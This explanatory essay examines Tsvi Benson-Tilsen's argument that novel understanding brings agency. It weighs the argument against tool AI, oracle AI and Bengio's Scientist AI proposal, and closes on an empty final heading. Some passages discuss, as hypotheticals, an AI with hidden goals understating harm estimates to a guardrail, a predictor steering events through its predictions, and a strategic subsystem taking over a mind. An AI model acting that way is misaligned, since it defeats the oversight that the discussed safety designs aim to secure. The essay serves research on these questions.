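# Does novel understanding imply novel agency? Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's argument and the case for non-agentic science AI

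## The question, and the proposals it bears on

An open question in AI safety is whether an AI could discover things that no human understands without having goals of its own. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns *agency*, which means acting coherently to bring about some outcomes and not others, by choosing goals, plans and actions. A capable agent that pursues the wrong outcomes could be very hard to stop. One old proposal is therefore to build a *non-agentic AI*, which answers, explains or predicts without pursuing outcomes in the world. If such a system could also do deep research, people could ask it for cures, or for help with making agents safe, without having to trust a powerful agent. But if any AI capable of such research must also have goals, the proposal fails for the work where it would be most useful.

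Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher trained in mathematics, has given reasons to think that discovery brings goals with it. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, in June 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*. On Manifund, he now describes his work as human intelligence enhancement.

### The essay and its vocabulary

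Benson-Tilsen finished his essay on 17 October 2022 and posted it in 2023 to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He begins by arguing that, to have large effects on the world, a mind must understand a great deal about it. The mind must therefore gain a lot of new understanding, and gaining understanding changes the mind. He then asks whether that change must include a change in the mind's values. Most of the rest of the essay lists reasons to think it must, though he calls the conclusion of one of the main ones unclear. His central term, *novel understanding*, means concepts and explanations that a mind did not have before and can now use.

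Benson-Tilsen says at the start that his terms are loose. He admits to some laziness, but the looseness is also deliberate. He states his claims in absolute form so that if a word shifts its meaning from one claim to the next, the contradiction will be visible, and a reader who cares about the claims may look for better concepts. This makes the essay hard to refute by pointing out an inconsistency, since he may have hoped someone would find it, but it also makes the essay hard to rely on.

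In the ordinary sense, an agent's values are the direction in which it pushes the world. Benson-Tilsen mostly uses "values" for something much wider, which he glosses as "control": any way in which parts of a mind give structure to that mind, to each other or to the world. His borderline case is a thermostat, which plainly controls the temperature of a room but has values "only ambiguously and at a stretch". He uses this wide sense because he thinks that everything people call values is some kind of control, specifically the kind exerted by minds that have large effects on the world. Since thermostats have no such effects, the control that does have them must be of some special form, and he thinks it probably has a structure that people could come to understand.

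In the wide sense, any coherent idea exerts a little control, so the claim that new understanding brings new "values" is nearly trivial. In the ordinary sense, the claim is alarming, because it means that a mind that learns enough will start to steer the world toward different outcomes. An argument for the trivial claim does not by itself support the alarming one.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't carefully separate "mind" from "agency" either. He uses "mind" for what has to do with thought, concepts, investigation and truth, and "agency" for what has to do with goals, strategy, deciding and making things happen. He then adds that "mind comes from agency". Anyone who hopes for a non-agentic research AI will want to dispute this claim, because they are betting that an AI can have a good deal of what he calls mind with very little of what he calls agency. If the claim were only a stipulation about words,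 it would settle nothing about machines, so his argument has to depend on the reasons he gives later.

Benson-Tilsen has continued to work on this problem. In a companion piece, *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, he lists two difficulties with a mind that gains a lot of novel understanding. The first, which he discusses under "pressure towards agency", is that such a mind will probably also have large effects on the world. The second is that existing concepts of values and agency do not explain what determines the direction of those effects, or how an observer could specify it. In *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), he calls the idea of values "promissory" and states the alignment problem almost without it, as the problem of making a highly capable mind whose ultimate effects depend on the judgement of its human operators.

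### Tool AI and oracle AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for an AI without goals in May 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that it assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best. It plans routes far better than he does, but it has no reason to trick him into taking one.

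Karnofsky wrote out the distinction between agents and tools as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user the calculation, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. Programmers can choose the tool's second step wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all existing software. He considered it a category error to say that such a program "wants" something.

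Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can report which data and why, and people can decide whether to collect them. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works by listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any of them out, in which case people could always omit the final step. He thought a general AI in tool mode might help so much with designing a safe agent that it would make the institute's earlier work on that problem moot.

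The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not written a clear argument answering the point about tools. A month later its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, answered it. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which a tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as other designs, and added that few leading thinkers on general AI were proposing one.

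An *oracle AI* is a similar idea with a different origin. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box*, appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in June 2012, within weeks of Karnofsky's post. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and reviews ways of controlling one. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Their view that an oracle needs controlling was far from Karnofsky's view of his tool. He complained that discussions of oracles described either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent with a carefully built wish to be helpful, whereas his tool would have no wishes to contain or perfect.

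### Competition, and long tasks

The most common objection is economic. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave it its fullest form in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which starts with the human who reads the tool's output and decides what to do. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed, and a rival who removes the person will win. In chess, too, the human became a hindrance. Players first used programs to check for blunders, later chose among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 mostly introduced errors.

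Branwen adds an argument about intelligence that matters more for research. The methods by which a system learns to act also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known that a trial that can stop early, or shift its effort towards whatever is hard to estimate, often needs far fewer observations than one with a fixed plan. Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, so the best agent can at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help. This leaves open how large the gap is and whether a tool could still be good enough to find a cure. Karnofsky's tool can also recommend the next experiment, though Branwen would answer that waiting for a person to approve it takes time.

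Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the economic argument in August 2019 with *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*. Byrnes argued that every safe design will face a stronger and less safe rival, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere, and oracles are a good place to stop. Oracles alone could speed up technology and improve human decisions. If they proved too weak, people could ask them for advice on building better successors. A rule that a general AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" would be simpler for auditors to check than a rule limiting an agent's impact. Converting an oracle into an unrestrained agent would also probably take more work than converting a well-behaved agent, though Byrnes was unsure how much more.

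Byrnes marked all this as low-confidence. When a reader objected that nobody knows how to build an oracle that isn't secretly an agent, he answered that he was assuming a solution to that problem and arguing only that it was worth solving. In 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He has since come to doubt that non-agentic systems would be powerful enough, because he expects agents to come up with new ideas and inventions in a way that non-agents can't. This doubt is much closer to Benson-Tilsen's worry than to Branwen's point about speed.

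Nate Soares, also of MIRI, focuses on long tasks in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about what goes on inside it. A blender does not want to blend apples, but if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself and found a socket, people would start to talk as though it did. Large engineering projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that finishes them has to resume pursuing its target after each one. Soares therefore treats success at long tasks and wanting, in this sense, as more or less the same thing. He adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the system's makers intended.

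Soares calls his own post vague, and readers questioned how it applies to systems that only answer questions. A language model can explain how to get around a series of obstacles without acting on them itself. If it is connected to machinery that carries out its suggestions, the combined system may want things in Soares's sense, but the model alone does not. A later reviewer of the post named oracle AIs as one possible exception to its argument. The reply was that a system good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals too. On that view, research is itself a long task, even when its only visible product is an answer. Soares's definition does not settle the matter, because it is based on outcomes in the world, and a system that only answers questions may produce none by itself.

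### An objection that starts from understanding

Benson-Tilsen's objection depends only on how much the system newly understands. He holds that understanding needs a mind to use and extend it, and that such a mind comes with agency. His objection would therefore still apply if a treaty removed all competition and people only asked the AI short questions and never let it carry out a project. Under those conditions, Branwen's economic argument would no longer apply, and Soares's would be much weaker.

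Karnofsky's two-step scheme puts agency entirely in the second step, where the program either displays its result or acts on it. But to work out which molecule would cure a disease that nobody understands, the system would have to form new concepts in the first step, and if Benson-Tilsen is right, agency would arise there. Having the program display its result instead of acting on it would not remove that agency. Branwen's argument about intelligence also concerns the first step, but he claims that agency makes learning more efficient, so a non-agentic tool could still work, only more slowly. On the strongest reading of Benson-Tilsen, a non-agentic tool could not do the first step even slowly.

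In *Superintelligence*, as Branwen reports, Bostrom similarly warned that learning more about the world could change what an oracle counts as "staying inside the box." But his oracle starts with a goal whose meaning then changes, whereas a tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goal.

Benson-Tilsen's essay does not mention tool AI, oracle AI or any other plan for a research AI, and it predates the most developed one, the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. He asks what happens to a mind's values as it learns. Applying his argument to a machine built to have no values is an inference, and it needs a premise he does not supply, that the agency that comes with new understanding would be in the machine. He allows that it can be elsewhere. When a person has a new idea and works it into their own thinking, the agency involved is roughly the agency that was there before.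 A defender of tool AI could reply that the same is true when a scientist gets answers from a tool, because the scientist supplies the agency. This reply is most plausible when the scientist can follow the answers, but people hope a research AI will find things that nobody can follow at first.

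## Benson-Tilsen's case that new understanding brings new agency

### Advice that its user cannot check

When scientists cannot follow a research AI's answer, they must either trust it or do without it. Benson-Tilsen thinks the parts of a single mind are often in the same position. Most parts do not understand a given subject themselves, so the mind's understanding of it reaches them only as a prediction, a plan, a design or a cue about where to look. This changes how they act, so the understanding exerts some control over them. To be sure that the control was neutral, they would have to understand the subject themselves.

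A mind can check some of what it relies on by rediscovering it. Someone who doubted their knowledge of Kirchhoff's laws, which relate the currents and voltages in an electrical circuit, could rederive them by observing circuits or by reasoning about electrons. Benson-Tilsen replies that this takes a lot of work and may still miss something, because the facts may leave a choice about how to understand them. Similarly, an adviser who says only true things can still influence a decision by choosing which ones to mention.

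But being unable to rule out a hidden influence is not evidence that one exists. Benson-Tilsen allows for this by calling the control only "potentially" value-laden. His point is a good reason to be careful with answers that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that their source has goals. Wrong answers from a source without goals can mislead people just as badly.

### Why an idea needs a mind

A program that simulates a coffee cup in three dimensions contains some knowledge about cups, but without more work, that knowledge isn't connected to any ability to pick up a cup, talk about it, classify it or learn more about it. A person's idea of a cup is connected to all of these abilities, and Benson-Tilsen thinks those connections give the idea its meaning. Some ideas are usable only by something with nearly a whole mind. For example, the advice to try an easier, related question is useless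 to anything that cannot ask questions and see how one resembles another.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that ideas have to grow. He calls an idea *provisional* if a mind ought to treat it as open to revision, whether or not anyone ever revises it. One of his examples in *Provisionality* (2023) is the mathematical function, which mathematicians kept broadening while preserving much of its earlier character. He suspects that every idea is at least slightly provisional, since new situations can always arise. Something has to investigate and extend the idea, and he thinks only a mind can. Because he holds that mind comes from agency, he concludes that agency accompanies all novel understanding.

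The agency need not be new, however. A person who absorbs an idea remains roughly the same agent. New agency has to appear only when understanding arrives faster than the existing agent can *integrate* it, or make it part of its own thinking. For research AI, this argument therefore gives reason to expect a new agent only if the AI produces findings faster than scientists can absorb them.

The coffee cup example also doesn't establish where the necessary mind has to be. An engineer can use the simulation to design a better cup and supply the missing abilities. People can also use some provisional ideas without extending them, as when doctors successfully prescribe a drug while the theory behind it is incomplete. The argument is stronger for a system meant to keep discovering things, because the system would have to extend its own ideas many times before a person looked at them. Even then,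 the argument depends on the premise that mind comes from agency, for which Benson-Tilsen gives little separate support.

### Knowledge that serves other goals

The scientists who first studied radioactive materials were curious about the world and hoped for abundant energy, but their work made nuclear weapons possible. Benson-Tilsen generalizes from this that an agent looks for understanding to help with its own goals, but the understanding usually helps with other goals too. It therefore strengthens any agent that has those goals. In the nuclear case those agents were governments that already existed, and the physics gave them more power to do what they wanted without creating a new agent. The conclusion that new understanding brings new agency follows only if something within the mind itself could take up the knowledge and use it.

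In *Wildfire of strategicness* (2023), Benson-Tilsen supposes, for the sake of argument, that a mind could make many difficult goals achievable without having large effects on the world. In *Possibilizing vs actualizing*, he says it is unclear whether the distinction between making goals achievable and having such effects is real. He compares such a mind to a forest filling with dry grass. If part of the mind began to act strategically, it could recruit all the knowledge around it, and the rest of the mind would have no strong goals that might lead it to resist. To notice and stop a takeover, the rest would need to understand a lot about how takeovers work, and the strategic part could use that knowledge too.

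Benson-Tilsen says the argument is far from watertight. One reader objected that a mind with no strong goals overall may still contain parts that resist. He called this a good point, but still expected the parts of most minds to be separable enough for a newcomer to exploit. When another reader asked about the mechanism, he agreed that the strategic part would basically only need to connect knowledge of how to reach outcomes with some means of acting, and added that the process would speed up. This explains how strategic behaviour might spread through a mind but not why it would start.

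### What a successful search finds

Benson-Tilsen argues that the harder the problem a program solves, the more it must come to understand that was not in the problem's statement. A program that has gained a lot of understanding can probably gain more, because a general ability to find things out explains its success more simply than a long list of unrelated tricks. In his view, anything that can keep gaining understanding almost without limit is a mind, and minds have agency. People who ran such a program to solve a problem they could not solve themselves would therefore get an agent as well as a solution.

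The argument's weak point is the jump from much understanding to almost unlimited understanding. A program can become superhuman at chess without being able to learn chemistry. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, completed in March 2023, Benson-Tilsen uses a simple, perfect chess program as an example of something an observer can understand without following its search. The program would win any winnable position and, against an ordinary opponent, have no other effects.

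In the same essay, he concedes more broadly that an observer can ignore how a search found its answer if the answer is unique, people can verify it, and the search is implemented perfectly. For example, the only prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying them, and the answer would be the same whether it came from a simple loop or a scheming mind. The answer must be unique because otherwise the search could choose among several correct answers for reasons of its own. Most research that people want from AI fails at least one of these conditions. Many different molecules might treat a disease, and a trial of one of them can take years and still miss a rare side effect.

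A month after the original essay, in *Shell games* (2022), Benson-Tilsen compared some plans for safe AI to designs for perpetual-motion machines. The inventor of such a machine can explain each part plausibly, because the missing work always seems to come from a part that nobody is examining. Benson-Tilsen recommends asking when an AI gains its new understanding. If it gains it while in use, its designers must explain why the learning will not change what steers the AI. If it gains it in training, they must explain how training could produce understanding of situations that were not available during training.

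This is a good test of a proposal, but it does not show that every proposal fails. Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a visibly safe, non-agentic search could find the crucial understanding, and says such a search would be a large advance. A later reviewer of the post warned that an analogy by itself proves little. Perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, but nobody has established a comparable law linking understanding to agency.

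### When a concept splits in two

Another of his reasons is that new understanding can make an agent's values, in the ordinary sense, ambiguous. To prefer some possible worlds to others, an agent must be able to describe them. It describes them using its *ontology*, the set of concepts it uses to think about the world, which Benson-Tilsen also calls its language. When the agent integrates new understanding, its ontology changes, and a preference that was clear in the old concepts may have several translations into the new ones.

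Heat is an example, though the essay doesn't use it. Suppose an agent values "hotness" and has never distinguished temperature from quantity of heat. It must choose between 1 kg of water at 80 °C and 10 kg at 30 °C. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about one kilocalorie, so the smaller amount holds 80 kcal above 0 °C and the larger one holds 300. The agent should take the first if hotness means temperature and the second if it means heat. But even if it means heat, the ranking depends on the baseline. Counted from 25 °C, the smaller amount holds 55 kcal and the larger one 50, so the ranking reverses. The agent's old concept of hotness doesn't determine which quantity or baseline to use, because the agent had never needed to decide.

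De Blanc (2011) described this kind of problem, since known as an *ontological crisis*, and proposed a partial remedy in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The remedy uses a map, φ, that converts each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, the agent can value a new state by averaging U over that distribution. A program searches for φ and a second map in the opposite direction, choosing the pair that lets each ontology reproduce the other's predictions about movement and sensation as closely as possible.

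De Blanc tested this on an agent that wanted to stand at the right end of a corridor and learned that the corridor had five positions, not four as it had believed. The program matched the old right end to the new one, so the goal survived. It matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would have given the new middle position about half the full value, although the original goal didn't imply this. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

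Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes as a default that a new theory of what things are made of should not affect what people value. Someone who valued subjective experience before learning that people are made of parts should go on valuing it afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Which values are stable under ontology* goes further, using the example of a person who values faith in God and then meets evidence against it. In the commenter's view, either the person values faith so much that they refuse to change their mind, or they really valued something connected with it, such as a sense of purpose, and can now pursue that directly, or they never valued faith itself. Both arguments work best when there is a fact about what the person valued all along. In the water example there may be no such fact, and the agent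 can keep valuing hotness only by deciding what "hotness" will now mean.

Benson-Tilsen himself asks why an agent could not keep deciding by its old values and follow new understanding only when the predicted consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the old terms. The agent that values hotness could still light a fire under a pot, which raises both temperature and heat, and it could decline to choose between the two amounts of water. The same rule would allow a good deal of research. A cure might depend on biology that no human understands, but "the patient recovered" describes the result in familiar terms.

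His rule follows the spirit of *Conservative concept*, a LessWrong entry about teaching an AI narrow categories. Given a few examples of burritos, the AI should learn a fairly simple rule that admits as little else as possible, so that it does not make a poisonous burrito just because nobody warned it about that poison. It could also report unusual steps in a plan so that a person can check them. However, *Conservative concept* warns that a powerful search might find a dangerous case that still fits the narrow rule. Similarly, a patient could recover after a treatment that also does harm the old concepts do not cover.

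### Value drift or conflict

Benson-Tilsen ends his list with a dilemma about an agent, A, that gains a large amount of novel understanding. If A integrates all of it, he writes, then A's values have shifted. If A integrates almost none of it, the understanding came with another agent, B, and the two are in conflict. His example of the second case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. It can find any novel understanding, but its programmer has not integrated what it finds, and the result may be an agency in conflict with the programmer.

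The essay does not mention research AI, but if its argument is applied there, A would be the scientists and B the AI. The scientists could study the AI's discoveries until they understood them, which might change what they want. Or they could use the discoveries without understanding them, and depend on a system whose direction they could not check.

Neither half of the dilemma follows from Benson-Tilsen's earlier argument. He says that complete integration shifts an agent's values, but he has just said it is unclear whether integrated understanding does so. And a second agent may share the first one's goals or be too weak to matter, so it need not be an opponent. The argument falls short largely because he uses "values" so broadly that a mind's values shift whenever it learns anything. Yet he describes the control that a processor exerts when it sorts a list as "maybe value-free". To establish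 value drift in the ordinary sense, he would have to show that the added control makes the mind push the world toward different outcomes. His argument from ontology comes closest to showing this, but he is least sure of that argument.

The dilemma also covers only the two extremes. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* describes a middle case, which Benson-Tilsen calls "possession by proxy". A person who knows nothing about pipes can hire a plumber. The customer knows that the plumber can replace a faulty valve but not soundproof a room, and can see whether the leak has stopped. This partial integration causes no obvious change in the customer's values and no serious conflict with the plumber.

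Hiring a plumber works partly because plumbers' abilities do not change much. Benson-Tilsen points out that a mind that keeps learning will find new uses for its old skills, so a customer's picture of what it can do goes out of date. For a research AI, partial integration therefore seems to be a real way around the argument as long as people can recognise success in their own terms and the system's abilities stay roughly the same. It becomes less reliable as the system's discoveries start to change what the system can do.

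In a closing parenthesis, Benson-Tilsen answers that integrated understanding is probably desirable and that human values "must be compatible with that somehow". He adds that making advanced AI safe is mainly a matter of integration rather than mechanism design, which means arranging rules and incentives so that parties with different goals produce a good result. His answer makes the dilemma less stark. If some change in values is a normal part of learning, the question is which changes people would accept, and he leaves that open.

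### Why goals might appear, and which values would last

In a later piece, *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, Benson-Tilsen tries to explain where the agency would come from. He argues that a mind has to investigate unfamiliar subjects on its own to gain a lot of novelty, and that this may be impossible to separate from agency. His example is the discovery that truth in general is a topic worth studying. An agent free to explore any subject would make this discovery, because the idea helps with almost any goal. He allows that agency may be only the easiest way to reach such discoveries, and asks what other ways there could be. One candidate is for scientists to choose every topic, but the system could then investigate only topics they had already thought of.

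In a 2024 note in *TsviBT's Shortform*, his page of brief posts, Benson-Tilsen considers what would survive so much learning. He argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. Deep change implies strong goal-pursuits acting on everything in the mind, so nothing lasts unless something preserves it. Any property that people care about, such as not killing everyone, must therefore be *reflectively stable*, meaning that the mind will preserve it while remaking itself. Having no goals would also need to be reflectively stable. But the step from deep change to strong goal-pursuits assumes the point in dispute about non-agentic AI, since a system could also change a great deal because an outside training process keeps adjusting it to predict better. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges exceptions and possible ways around his argument but doesn't list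 them.

In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen questions whether values are a separate part of a mind. A friendship, he writes, consists partly of habits of attention, such as noticing the friend on a busy street, and of skills that work best in the friend's company. If someone lost every memory and habit connected with the friend, it is hard to see what would remain of the friendship. Liking blueberries also depends on being able to recognise and pick them. If values are spread through a mind like this, new understanding can hardly avoid affecting them. Benson-Tilsen is confident of this only for humans as they are now, and he answers "Maybe!" when he considers whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its abilities.

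The same essay suggests how a value could last through much learning. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to settle questions about budgets and laws, but that value doesn't commit them to any particular answer. They also want it to settle questions nobody has thought of yet, so their value can extend to new subjects without being replaced. But the value survives only if the parliament can understand new developments. If a powerful technology appears that it cannot understand, power will pass to whoever can use the technology, and they will have no reason to hand that power back. Benson-Tilsen adds that the new technology might be a way of thinking, which is much harder to notice than a weapon. A rule that scientists must approve everything a research AI does would face the same difficulty, because the scientists would have to understand the AI's new ways of thinking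 well enough to notice when it was using one to get around the rule.

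## The case for a research AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI, thinks that an AI could make discoveries without having goals. According to an overview on LawZero's research page, the guiding idea is that understanding, "even of arbitrary depth and scope", can come without any preference about how the world unfolds. This is almost the reverse of Benson-Tilsen's view.

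*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system based on this principle, called *Scientist AI*. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities. People could use it for research and to check what riskier AIs were about to do.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals. As an extra precaution, its only action is to report probabilities.

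A chess program is goal-directed in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to give accurate probabilities that a photo shows a cat has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its training counted mistakes about cats twice. A language model that has only learned to continue text isn't goal-directed by this definition. But the people who wrote the text had goals, so the model may write as someone pursuing a goal would. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a system that explains what people write instead of imitating it.

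Proponents also say that a system can model agents without being one. For example, it could predict that a fraudster will lie without lying itself. But every scientist so far has been an agent, so there is no example of deep discovery without one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* concedes that the core of the system is not really a scientist, and compares it to a network of theories that people can question. Whether such a system could make discoveries therefore depends on the details of its design.

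### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of that design. Software would first rewrite the training data as statements that are either true or false. It would record a statement as fact only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. It would record everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time.

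For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The dataset would record that the society made this claim in 2025, and that record is true even though the claim is false. The dataset could also record text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because it is true that someone said it.

This sorting keeps the system from accepting a claim merely because many people repeat it. It also removes the pressure to write as people do. If a character in a novel schemes to avoid death, the system treats the passage as evidence about the novel and its author, and has no reason to continue the scheme.

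### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component, the *Predictor*, takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give after seeing the same data. Such a reasoner averages the predictions of all the theories, weighting each theory by its prior probability times the probability that the theory gives to the data. Theories that take longer to state have lower priors. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for theories of the whole world, so a neural network would approximate it.

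A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might help answer a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks whether a compound lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes that the compound blocks a certain receptor. The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7. It also gives the compound a 0.9 chance of working if it blocks the receptor and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. The combined answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and the user can see the reasoning behind it. Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. This gives the Predictor practice at judging truth on subjects where the data contain almost only claims.

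The Explainer matters most for novel understanding, because new theories would have to come from it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to a visually impaired person's search for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Unless the person stands on every spot, they may miss a peak. One remedy is to give the system every theory humans already have, so that it overlooks none of them, but it might still never find a better one. The design therefore specifies how to judge a new theory much more clearly than how to come up with one.

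### Training that ignores consequences

An accurate predictor could still influence the events it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer asked to predict his team's result. He can predict a defeat and then play badly to help make it happen. If training rewarded an AI whenever its published predictions came true, it could learn to do something similar.

*Consequence-invariant training* is meant to prevent this. No part of the training may depend on what the Predictor's answers cause, or would cause, once people use them. This covers the score that training optimizes, the way it adjusts the network and the choice of which version to keep. The dataset also stays fixed during each run. If people later observe the effects of an answer, they can add their observations to the data for a later run, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects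 of its own answers, since those effects are facts about the world.

Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. Some ways of relabelling the future leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and publishing a prediction that it will move right makes that move more likely. Swapping left and right leaves the setup unchanged. If a Predictor with this symmetry leans right at −3, it must lean left equally strongly at 3. So it can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point, because it would have to lean right at both −3 and 3. But it could steer the number to 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

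The paper acknowledges this gap. It also applies the symmetry only to the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. The rule removes a direct incentive to form goals, but goals could still form by accident.

### The guardrail

A *scaffold* of ordinary, inspectable code around the model, rather than the Predictor itself, selects the questions and controls whether the answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

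In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would and a 30% probability that telling the user this would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

The formal rule compares the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), with and without the answer. LawZero doesn't give the probability of harm without the answer. If it were 1%, an invented figure, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, or about 42 times. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3.75, so the scaffold would withhold the answer if its threshold were 3.75 or lower.

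Answers that each pass this test could together do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the extra risk from everything the system releases. They assume that an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail would stay within this limit, and say developers would have to check this assumption for each use. The guardrail also depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, which a Predictor with a hidden goal could understate. The safety theorem concerns this possibility.

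### The safety bound

A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe, compared with never answering at all. Training starts from a random network and involves further randomness along the way, so it could produce many different Predictors. The theorem limits the chance that it produces a dangerous one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

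Suppose we sort all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce into groups with about the same loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each group is at most C_bad times R_shell. The overall dangerous fraction is an average over the groups, so it can't exceed that product either.

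Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, the limit is one in ten, which would be far too high for a powerful system. The theorem holds in both cases. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, the Predictor serves as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The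 errors would not be independent if a Predictor had a hidden goal, because that one goal could produce all 10,000. They answer that Predictors with such a goal would still be rare among those with the same loss, and that training gives no signal that favours them.

That answer is convincing for random errors, but Benson-Tilsen's argument would put it in doubt. If a mind needs agency to reach deep understanding, the Predictors that understand the most may often have goals, and R_shell could be large in the groups with the lowest loss. Researchers could partly test this by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

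Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal reasoner, so the whole system becomes as safe as that reasoner would be behind the same guardrail. The result doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors people would use in practice.

### Who chooses the experiments

Research also involves deciding what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI would have to run experiments, gather information and adapt to what it finds, all of which seem to need an agent. They reply that the agency can be in the scaffold or in the people who use the system. The Predictor would only estimate probabilities, while code that anyone can inspect would select which database to search or which simulation to run. This is the closest they come to answering Benson-Tilsen, whom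 they do not cite.

A scaffold could use the Predictor to estimate the results of ten experiments, rank the experiments by a rule that scientists wrote, and send the best one to a laboratory for approval. The Predictor would receive the results only as information relevant to the current question. If a learned component chose the tools, its training should reward it for bringing the Predictor's answers closer to the ideal ones, and never for effects in the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that the argument would no longer apply if developers trained the Predictor itself on the consequences of its actions.

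This gives a fairly clear answer to Benson-Tilsen's question about when an AI gains its new understanding. Most of it would come from training on fixed data, and the rest from longer reasoning with the Explainer and from new data that people add before the next training run. The Predictor would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan.

However, the scaffold is only partly transparent. Anyone can read the rule that ranks the experiments, but the rule uses the Predictor's estimates, which may depend on concepts that no human understands. Much of the reasoning behind the decision to act therefore stays hidden inside the network.

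### What the proposal leaves open

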